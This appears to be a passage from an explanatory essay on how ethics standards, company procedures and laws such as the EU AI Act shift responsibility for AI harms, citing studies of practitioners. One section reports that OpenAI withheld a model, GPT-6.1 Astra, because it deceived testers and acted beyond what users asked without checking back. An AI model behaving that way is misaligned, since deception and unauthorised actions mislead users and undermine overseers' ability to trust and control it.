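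IEEE 7000 covers an earlier stage of the work. IEEE (2021), a large professional organisation for engineers, launched it on 15 September 2021 as a method for analysing the human and social values relevant to a design. According to StandICT.eu's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, managers and engineers consult selected stakeholders to identify and rank ethical values, then trace them through to the system's requirements. For the flood software, a team might have talked to people living near the boundary and then written the requirement "No eligible household loses cover because of rounding" before the client had settled on her preferred feature.

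The process cannot guarantee that result. A team chooses which stakeholders to consult, and might rank speed or low cost above accuracy. According to the joint edition (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. It helps a team find the questions, but the team must work out the threshold itself. IEEE lists the standard as active, and its working group has no current project.

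NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* is the least demanding of the three. NIST's page for the framework lists several additions since its release on 26 January 2023, including a July 2024 profile that proposes actions for managing the risks of generative AI. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure.

The agency is now revising the main document, partly for political reasons. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains in a note on the update that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An employee who has used one of those passages to justify a check on a product may soon need another justification. Putting an ethical question into a shared standard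 protects it from a change of manager, but whoever controls the standard can still change or remove it.

### From the certificate to the team

None of these documents contains a rule about rounding coordinates, so a company is left to write its own and make sure its engineers know about it. *Engaged AI Governance*, by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), describes how difficult this can be even in a very small company. The startup they studied had about ten people in development and related roles and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Jarvers was its AI governance officer.

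The certificate showed that the company had policies and procedures, but did not mean that the developers knew what their product had to do. Until a workshop in November 2025, AI governance existed mainly in the officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely consulted. In the 90-minute workshop, eight team members worked through requirements drawn from the European Union's AI law. One resulting action was to tell the team about the company's existing ISO/IEC 42001 risk management.

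The researchers and the company's chief technology officer then turned the team's ideas into a 12-month plan, with concrete actions entered as tickets in the company's existing project management system. A ticket places a task among an engineer's other work, which a line in a policy may not do. The team also set up a tool to log what its AI system did at each step. The law requires logging for high-risk systems, but the developers wanted the tool anyway because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete.

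Even so, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. The governance officer kept final responsibility for compliance. This can be seen as a success because a named person carries the duty instead of the developers, but the officer cannot attend every meeting, and an engineer who has never heard of a rule cannot cite it to a client. The officer also ran the study, although an outside co-facilitator took separate notes. The study covered only one company, which was already willing to prepare for regulation, so it is weak evidence about companies whose managers would rather avoid the subject.

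### Feeling protected by a rule nobody can recite

Some practitioners feel protected by their employer's standards even though they don't know what those standards are. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, reported 21 interviews in Australia, split equally between private companies, the public sector and universities. One interviewee from a private company called their employer "a highly, highly ethical company" and said that its motto drove its operations, but could not remember what the acronyms in the motto stood for. Orr and Davis found that practitioners often could not recite such mottos or recall the wording of company documents, yet still felt "driven and protected" by the organisation's values.

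An engineer could benefit from a release procedure without memorising it. Few people can recite the fire regulations for their office, but the regulations still make them safer because someone else checks the exits. If a company has a motto with no threshold or owner behind it, there is no such check, and employees' confidence rests only on their good opinion of the employer. That confidence may make them less watchful.

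Orr and Davis asked practitioners how they saw their responsibilities, but did not test whether any standard had protected them or anyone else. They finished their interviews by 2019, before any of the three documents was published. Their study is early evidence that company rules can relieve people of a sense of responsibility, but it does not show that the responsibility has passed to someone who will act on it.

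The interviews also show that much of the judgement stays with the technical expert. One academic said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Another had only an afternoon to improve a system and did not want to spend a week on it. A public-sector practitioner admitted that people in the field often make trade-offs "naively", based on their own experience, without understanding what the trade-offs mean for others.

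The number of decimal places in a coordinate is this kind of choice. Many clients would not realise there was a choice to make, and a senior manager might never hear about it. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees said that accountability didn't come up in discussions with clients because the clients did not understand the algorithms well enough to raise it. A company standard can require engineers to report such choices, but somebody with technical knowledge has to recognise them.

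Where the company has no clear position, the client's wishes tend to prevail. A private-sector interviewee said their firm would advise clients and refuse to break the law for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". The flood engineer's manager seems to have taken much the same view.

### Footholds for people who still have to argue

A rule can help an ethics advocate even if it does not decide the issue. Wong compares useful provisions to "handholds" because people can use them for support when they press for a change. At a company that follows the NIST framework, for example, a user experience researcher whose manager leaves her out of a meeting can point to the recommendation to involve experts like her, without first having to prove that her expertise is relevant.

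Wong also cites research by Deng and colleagues, who observed that privacy impact assessments gave technology workers new opportunities to advocate for fairness. Wong calls this "piggybacking". A privacy assessment is already scheduled, so someone worried about unfair treatment can raise it there instead of persuading busy colleagues to attend a separate meeting about ethics.

The flood engineer might have used this route. The location of someone's home can be personal data, so an assessment would probably have required the client to explain why she wanted to round it. He could then have asked which homeowners would lose out. But the outcome would still have depended on the privacy reviewer, who might have welcomed rounding because it makes a home harder to identify, or ruled that insurance refusals were outside the scope of the review.

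Laws can provide similar openings. Wong describes a study by Grover of developers, mostly in North America, whose companies had to comply with the European Union's data protection regulation. The developers could help shape how their employers interpreted the "spirit of the law", which gave them some say in how their companies handled personal data. Wong suggests that people who draft rules should create such openings deliberately.

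Footholds relieve the individual less than a standard with a threshold and an owner does. The advocate still has to notice the problem, spot the opening and make the argument, and can still annoy a manager by doing so. But footholds can work for concerns that no drafter anticipated. They may also be easier to obtain, since a company that would never agree to a binding limit on its products might accept a requirement to consult one more expert.

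### A company standard that stopped a release

Company standards sometimes stop a valuable product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what users or testers had asked without checking back for further directions.

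Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra must have been expensive for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same month, especially in handling tasks without human help. OpenAI was releasing models very quickly and had launched two others the week before. Ali and colleagues found that launch deadlines usually work against ethics staff, but in this case the company cancelled the launch.

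OpenAI has published part of its procedure for such decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. That committee was created in May 2024 and oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026 the company confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

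On paper, then, an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model does not have to stop the release alone. But the public account of GPT-6.1 Astra leaves out most of what one would need to judge how well this works. It gives the reasons for the decision, but not the level of deception OpenAI would have accepted, the model's test scores or who made the decision. It is also unclear which document contained "the bar". The framework restricts releases based on a model's capabilities and safeguards, while Jain's reasons concerned this model's behaviour, so the company may have applied a different internal standard.

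Outsiders also can't tell how much responsibility the standard took off OpenAI's employees. If a failed test blocked the release automatically, the researchers who ran it only had to report the result. But if they had to spend weeks persuading executives that deception was serious enough to cancel a launch, the standard gave them something to cite, and much of the burden was still theirs. The company confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so similar disputes may have ended differently without outsiders hearing of them.

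OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers are unlikely to want software that deceives them or does things they have not authorised. In the flood case, by contrast, the feature's mistakes would have harmed people other than its buyers. OpenAI's decision to hold back an unreliable product shows that a company's standard can outweigh a launch date, but not that it would protect outsiders from a product that works as its buyer intends. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the advisory group's recommendations, so the executives who need new products to sell can release one against the group's advice.

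## What the law adds to company standards

OpenAI's executives can overrule the company's safety advisers, but they cannot repeal a law. Unlike a company standard, a law can also bind the company's competitors, give the company duties that outsiders can enforce, and protect employees who report a breach.

### When a rival can skip the test

Competitors matter because being careful costs money. Suppose two companies sell programs for ranking job applicants, like the one that marked down people who had taken time off to care for children. Each can test its program for such patterns before release or skip the test.

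The figures in this example are invented. Two companies compete in a market that yields €10 million a year in profit before the cost of testing, which is €1 million per company. If both test or neither does, they split that profit equally. If only one tests, its product comes out later and costs more, so it gets €2 million of that profit and its rival gets €8 million.

| Yearly profit | B tests | B skips the test |
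|---|---|---|
| A tests | A: €4m, B: €4m | A: €1m, B: €8m |
| A skips the test | A: €8m, B: €1m | A: €5m, B: €5m |

A earns €4 million more by skipping the test, whatever B does. If A's managers adopt a strict testing standard on their own, A gives up that money, and most employers still buy B's untested program. If a law requires both companies to test, each earns €4 million, four times what A earned as the only company that tested.

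A voluntary pact to test would be fragile. The companies make more when neither tests than when both do, because the harm falls on applicants, who don't choose the software. Each company would also gain by breaking the pact.

A law that nobody enforces would fail for the same reason. Testing is worthwhile only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds €4 million. If regulators catch one offender in four, the fine must be more than €16 million. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, caps fines for breaches of this kind at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small firm with a turnover of €30 million would therefore risk at most €900,000. But regulators can also order a product off the market, which might worry that firm much more than the fine.

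The table leaves out buyers who care about testing. Some employers would pay extra for a tested program, if only to avoid discrimination claims. With enough such customers, A's own standard could pay for itself.

### Duties for the maker and the user

According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the AI Act covers competitors based outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market, so B could not escape the Act by moving its headquarters.

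The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices. One is emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety purposes. An engineer whose manager wants software to read employees' moods can usually reply that it is illegal, and so could anyone hired to replace the engineer. The contractor whose manager wanted to track workers at all times would not have had such an easy answer, because location tracking is not on the list.

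Other uses, such as filtering job applications and assessing who can get a loan, count as "high-risk" and are lawful only under certain conditions. Most of the duties for these systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Before release, the provider must assess whether the system meets requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and some systems need an independent assessor. The provider must also run a quality management system, register the product in a public database and report serious incidents. Checking the ranking program for unfair patterns would become the company's legal duty, instead of a task that a conscientious engineer has to find time for.

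The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer choosing whom to interview. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the results and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation. The deployer must also assign human oversight to someone "sufficiently equipped and enabled" to exercise it. An employer that gave this job to a junior recruiter with no time to check the rankings would break the rule. No comparable rule protects the powerless "ethics owner" whom Spitzberg and Pei describe.

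These duties can pass from one company to another. An employer that starts using a general-purpose AI assistant to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the original maker then stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate and supply the necessary information.

The Act does not cover several of the cases that troubled engineers. Its high-risk list includes life and health insurance but not flood insurance, so it would not help the homeowners near the boundary, even if the rounding software counted as AI. It also exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although military use was the most common concern in the survey by Widder and colleagues.

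A fine under the Act also does not compensate anyone. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed interview, so the applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

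### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The Act states many requirements in general terms. For example, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", which is hardly more precise than the flood example's "suitably accurate". The EU leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how these standards are developed.

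1. The Commission requests a standard that covers particular legal requirements.
2. Experts at CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, draft it.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

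The last step is called the presumption of conformity. Companies may ignore the standard, but they then have to show in some other way that they comply with the law. This gives the standard, though voluntary, much more force than NIST's framework has.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that EN 18286, the first standard for the Act, sets out how a provider of AI systems should manage quality. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note on the timetable, recorded that the other standards were still in development.

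A company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but there is no presumption that its ranking program treats carers fairly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such as the one held by the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, brings no presumption. According to the Commission, that standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires.

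With a harmonised standard, an engineer can cite a clause instead of arguing about what "representative" means. A rejected applicant may welcome the standard less, because a system can meet it and still treat her badly, and the authority would then have to disprove the company's compliance. The wording matters a great deal, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request for more openness about how it is written.

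### Late standards, later duties

The EU's reliance on standards also delayed the law. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, so companies lacked the specifications meant to show them how to comply. The Commission then proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 8 July 2026, cites the late standards as one reason for the change. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

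| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
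| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

A company selling a ranking program in December 2026 has almost another year before the high-risk duties apply. Until then, an engineer who wants to test the program for bias has to rely on company policy and older laws.

The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to help them develop that understanding. Legislators justified the change by citing the burden on business, especially smaller firms. Like NIST's framework, a law can become weaker when the people who control it change their minds, although amending an EU law takes longer than revising voluntary guidance.

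### Protection for people who report

Regulators often cannot see what happens inside a company, so they depend partly on employees to tell them. Employees who report problems may face the kind of threats that the flood engineer and the aid worker described. Whistleblower laws make it illegal to punish people for certain reports, and those that cover AI differ widely.

| | EU whistleblower directive | California's SB 53 | US federal bill, S. 1792 |
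|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal advanced AI |
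| Remedy | Compensation and temporary court protection, under national law | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, and damages |
| Status | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; still in committee at its last recorded update, in June 2026 |

The EU protects the widest range of people. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel. But the directive protects reports about breaches of law, and most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Someone who reports an untested ranking program in December 2026 would probably need to point to a breach of another EU law, such as data protection law. The late standards have therefore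 also delayed some of the protection for objectors.

SB 53 covers far fewer people. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest projects use. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon. Dave, who feared becoming an unprotected whistleblower, might be covered if he did trust and safety work at such a company, but a colleague in sales who found the same evidence would not. California's older whistleblower law already protects employees who report lawbreaking, so SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting grave dangers that may be legal. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone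 who uses it.

The U.S. Senate's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect employees and contractors at ordinary companies who report to a regulator, Congress or their own supervisor. Protection for reports to a supervisor matters because most of the engineers who raised concerns did so inside their company. No contract could waive these rights. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages disclosures, and 22 groups signed a letter backing the bill.

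Someone earning $150,000 a year who lost eight months' pay, or $100,000, could recover $200,000 plus interest, but might wait a long time for it. Under the bill, workers must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can go to court only if there is no final decision within 180 days. An engineer on an H-1B visa generally has no more than 60 days to find a new job, so reinstatement could come too late for those who risk the most by speaking.

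S. 1792 may never become law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page last updated on 5 June 2026, shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced. House members introduced a companion bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

Even the broadest of these rules would have done little for Francine, because nothing suggests that her company was breaking the law by serving its client. The same may be true for the flood engineer, since the client's rounding may have been legal. Whistleblower laws protect people who report breaches or serious dangers, but not people who refuse to do lawful work. An engineer who wants protection for refusing such work still needs a company conscience policy or an employment law that covers refusal.

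### Engineers who sign and managers who answer

Law can also move responsibility towards individuals. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer generally has to sign and seal the plans for a large building or a bridge before officials will approve them. That engineer takes personal responsibility for the plans and can lose their licence for negligence.

This rule was tested after two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people. A change to the steel rods supporting the walkways had doubled the load on a crucial connection. The engineers argued that the steel fabricator was responsible for designing the connection. Missouri nevertheless revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. Although several firms had worked on the design,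 the engineers could not pass the duty on to somebody else because of the seal.

A licence also gives engineers power over the people who hire them. When the law requires a seal, an employer whose engineer refuses to give it can only ask another licensed engineer, who also stands to lose a career. The employer gains much less by firing a careful engineer if every lawful replacement has the same reason to refuse. The effect is similar to binding both companies in the payoff table.

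Few developers will sit an exam that employers and the law don't require. American software developers rarely need a licence, and many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products. The national council that sets engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime places personal responsibility on senior managers. It began with banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Regulators must approve the people who hold certain senior jobs, and each person has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager only if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to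 prevent it.

A software failure at the British bank TSB led to one such penalty. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use its services properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined the executive in charge, former chief information officer Carlos Abarca, rather than the programmers. He was fined £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly.

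The regime can also support people who object. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Cases against senior managers have been rare, though, so it is hard to say how much the threat of enforcement worries other senior managers.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Taking away a licence can work as a sanction in a profession that has settled what its members owe to others. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI development had not settled this. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. He thought the resemblance was misleading, because medicine has four things that make its principles work and AI development lacks all four.

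Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to put the patient's interests first. Developers at a private company owe their main duty to shareholders. Nobody involved in selling a program that ranks applicants has to put the applicants first, and the applicants are not its customers. Mittelstadt concluded that ethical decisions in AI become a competition between interests, whereas doctors and patients want roughly the same thing.

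Medicine also has a long professional history. Doctors have revised their codes after terrible failures, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never meet the people their systems harm. Medicine has also tested ways of turning principles into practice, through bodies such as ethics committees and licensing boards. Most methods for building values into technology had been tried in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

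The last thing missing was a serious penalty. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but an engineer expelled from a professional association such as the IEEE can usually carry on working. Developers therefore risked nothing by signing up to vague principles, and could improve their reputation.

One objection to Mittelstadt's comparison of AI with medicine is that hospitals have budgets too and private firms develop many treatments. Mittelstadt replied that strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients for profit, and that no equivalent regulation covered AI as a whole. He also admitted that medicine's standards have not entirely prevented negligence. His comparison shows what support a set of principles needs, but it does not show that copying medicine would make AI safe.

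Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to focus more on organisations, because attention to unethical individuals distracts from unethical business models. Licensing individuals is compatible with this focus on organisations if a licence works like an engineer's seal, which lets an individual block the employer. A licence that only exposed developers to punishment, without the power to hold up a release, would repeat the mistake he criticised of concentrating on individuals.

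Methods have changed the most since Mittelstadt's 2019 paper. IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 have been published since then, but publication doesn't prove that their methods work. The AI Act provides the broad legal framework that he said was missing, and companies can be fined for breaking it. But a provider's duty to limit the risks to an applicant is weaker than a doctor's duty to put a patient first. Developers in most countries can still work without a licence, so a reckless developer has little more to lose than in 2019. Lawmakers have mostly followed Mittelstadt's advice about organisations and not adopted his licensing proposal.

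### Naming a person or holding only the company liable

If a law makes only the company liable, the people who made the decision may never be penalised. The shareholders bear the fine, perhaps years later, when the executive who cancelled a test has moved to another job. If the law makes a named manager liable, she has a personal reason to ask about the test beforehand. This also helps the engineer, because a manager who ignores a written warning will find it hard to claim that she took reasonable steps. If only the company were liable, she might treat the warning as one business risk among many.

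There is also a good case for holding only the company liable. Mittelstadt noted that people can rarely trace a problem in an AI system back to one team member or action, and that often nobody fully understands the system. The ranking program might have gone wrong because of old hiring data, a rushed schedule and an employer who misused the scores. Punishing one person for all of this could be unfair, and it could let the company present a systemic failure as a personal one. A manager who fears punishment may also spend more effort on paperwork that protects her than on the product. Injured people also need a defendant who can pay, and Abarca's fine was less than a five-hundredth of TSB's.

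The argument about payment supports keeping the company liable, but it does not justify leaving everyone unnamed, since TSB and Abarca both paid. The worry about scapegoats is more serious, especially when a company can give the title to somebody junior, as Dave's experience suggests it might. The British regime reduces this danger by requiring approval of senior managers and penalising them only for their own failures.

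The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and, unlike a harmonised standard, brings no presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires providers of the most powerful models to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is effective. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. That requirement addresses the complaint about powerless ethics owners better than a job title does. But the code mainly settles who does what inside the company, and the company still pays any fines the AI Act imposes on model providers.

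Under the invented standard for the flood software, the managing director can overrule a refusal in writing. If the law held only the company liable, he could sign the override and treat any fine as a cost of keeping the client. His signature would be evidence against him if the law also required him personally to take reasonable steps.

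## What codes, standards and laws have been shown to change

A signature or a fine puts pressure on a particular person but may not change the product. To find out whether a rule changes anything, researchers have to compare what people do with and without it, and few have managed this for software. The most careful comparison concerns an ethics code that nobody enforces. Most of the evidence about laws and company procedures comes from asking practitioners what they think has changed.

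### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics to guide computing professionals' decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does so in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a technology company as its lead programmer, then read 11 short scenarios and chose what to do in each.

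The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. They told 29 students and 49 professionals that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, for either students or professionals.

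In one scenario, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a manager suggests writing software that detects when regulators are testing a device and makes the device comply with the law only during tests. Among the professionals, 43 per cent of those who had seen the code of ethics said they would start building the software, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not.

However, a sample this small can only reveal large effects, so the code might have a modest effect that a larger study would detect. In another scenario, an intensive care unit has not paid its bills, and a kill switch is about to shut down software that its equipment depends on. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 71 per cent would remove the switch, compared with 50 per cent of the others. This was the widest gap among the professionals, but 11 comparisons will occasionally produce a wide gap by chance,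 and it was not significant once the researchers had corrected for that. Recruiting the 105 professionals cost $4,000, so a much larger repeat would be affordable.

McNamara and colleagues tested whether reading a code changes what people say they would do. The code was not enforced, since nobody in the imaginary company checked the work against it and no participant risked losing a job or a licence. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder. But the participants played lead programmers with management duties, who had more power than Francine or the flood engineer, so lack of authority cannot fully explain why the code made no visible difference.

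The experiment was modelled on a 1998 study in which Cleek and Leonard gave similar scenarios to business students and also found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues list several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others in which a code made no difference. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the ACM experiment in arguing that AI needs regulation as well as guidelines. They may be right, but the experiment tested an unenforced code, so it isn't evidence that enforcement would work.

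News stories may have more influence than principles. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would build the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But the researchers did not randomise who had heard of the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

### What developers and websites did under privacy law

Developers who know what a law requires may still write software that does not comply with it. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study of 30 professional developers working on features covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Most of their software failed to comply, even when the researchers gave them explicit prompts about privacy and access to a privacy expert. Companies also commonly ask privacy experts to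 explain the requirements to developers, who often still fail to meet them, according to *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues, 2024).

The laboratory study shows how hard it is to follow the GDPR, but not whether software would have been worse without it. A better test is to compare what companies did before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

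This is some of the best evidence that a law can change what software does, because the researchers counted suppliers rather than relying on opinions. It also suggests that the change lasts where companies expect enforcement. But the number of suppliers is only a rough measure of privacy, since a site can send a lot of data to just one. Websites were also more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which increased the relative share of Google and Facebook.

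*Encoding Privacy* (Grover, 2022) describes how such changes come about inside a company. In September 2019 a team working on an app with about 500,000 daily users had to add privacy features to comply with a new Californian law. The developers were excited at first to shape protections for their users, but they could not tell exactly what counted as "selling" data, and the lawyers' guidance kept changing. With only weeks left, the main aim became releasing something that would show a good-faith effort. The team dropped features, made others harder to use and had little confidence that the result complied.

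The law probably did change this app, since the company had shown no sign of adding the features without it, but users got much less than the team had planned. Grover's draft draws on interviews with 14 technical workers who had helped their employers comply with the GDPR, the Californian law or both. Grover found that they could interpret particular clauses creatively to uphold the spirit of the law, but they doubted anyone could be certain of complying, because their products depended on systems that other people controlled. Even at a company as large as Facebook, staff wrote in a document leaked in 2022 that they could not confidently promise to keep a given kind of data from being used for a given purpose. A rule that requires such a promise can't work until someone builds a system that tracks the data.

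Grover found participants through personal contacts and had no comparison group, so the interviews help explain how compliance goes wrong but can't show how often it does. In a larger survey of 156 American developers in mid-2020, Ayalon and colleagues found that those who considered the GDPR more important also reported more privacy protections in their work. Developers' views of their managers accounted for part of this link. Those who rated the law as important tended to describe their managers as sincere about privacy, which was associated with stronger personal support for privacy and, in turn, better reported practice.

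The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot establish which came first. One of the questions about the law was whether developers had discussed privacy more often at work since the GDPR. Someone at a company that already cared about privacy might well say yes, and so appear to have been influenced by the law.

A survey of 362 software workers in 23 countries, which Ayalon and colleagues also cite, found that a company's culture shaped its privacy practices more than local law did. The two surveys may be compatible. Under the same law, a company that takes privacy seriously may assign staff and time to it while another does the minimum. If so, comparing countries will make the law's effect look small, because much of that effect depends on the employer.

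### More formal roles, but the same low priority

Research on AI has grown quickly, but little of it compares outcomes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, involving people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. The McNamara experiment is not among them because it came out earlier and did not concern AI.

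In the earlier studies covered by the review, responsible AI work usually depended on individual advocates, and developers sometimes found biases by accident or started checking for them after a casual conversation with colleagues. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often met people with dedicated jobs, such as AI ethics specialists and policy analysts, and many companies had regular procedures for testing fairness. Some employers included documentation in practitioners' performance targets, so it no longer depended entirely on goodwill.

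In one of the studies, researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is stronger evidence than comparing different people, but it is still based on impressions. In the review's other studies, the change may partly reflect whom researchers could find. Once companies create a job called "AI ethics specialist", researchers can recruit the people who hold it, and those people are likely to describe formal roles. The review also doesn't count how many companies have no such jobs.

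Regulation seems to have contributed to the shift. European practitioners were consistently more aware of these issues and often attributed this to the GDPR. Practitioners elsewhere used the risk of breaking a law to persuade managers to fund work that the managers had treated as optional. Companies also wrote policies and assigned staff in anticipation of rules that were not yet in force. The EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties may therefore have delayed some of this preparation as well as enforcement.

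A legal duty does not ensure that anyone has the time or skill to carry it out. Deng and colleagues discuss studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right expertise, and the testing remained improvised.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Papers from 2024 and 2025 still reported this. Practitioners described badly understaffed teams that had to fit their checks into product teams' schedules. The figure counts papers, not companies, and researchers who study obstacles are likely to find some. Even so, companies have clearly continued to give this work low priority after introducing formal roles for it.

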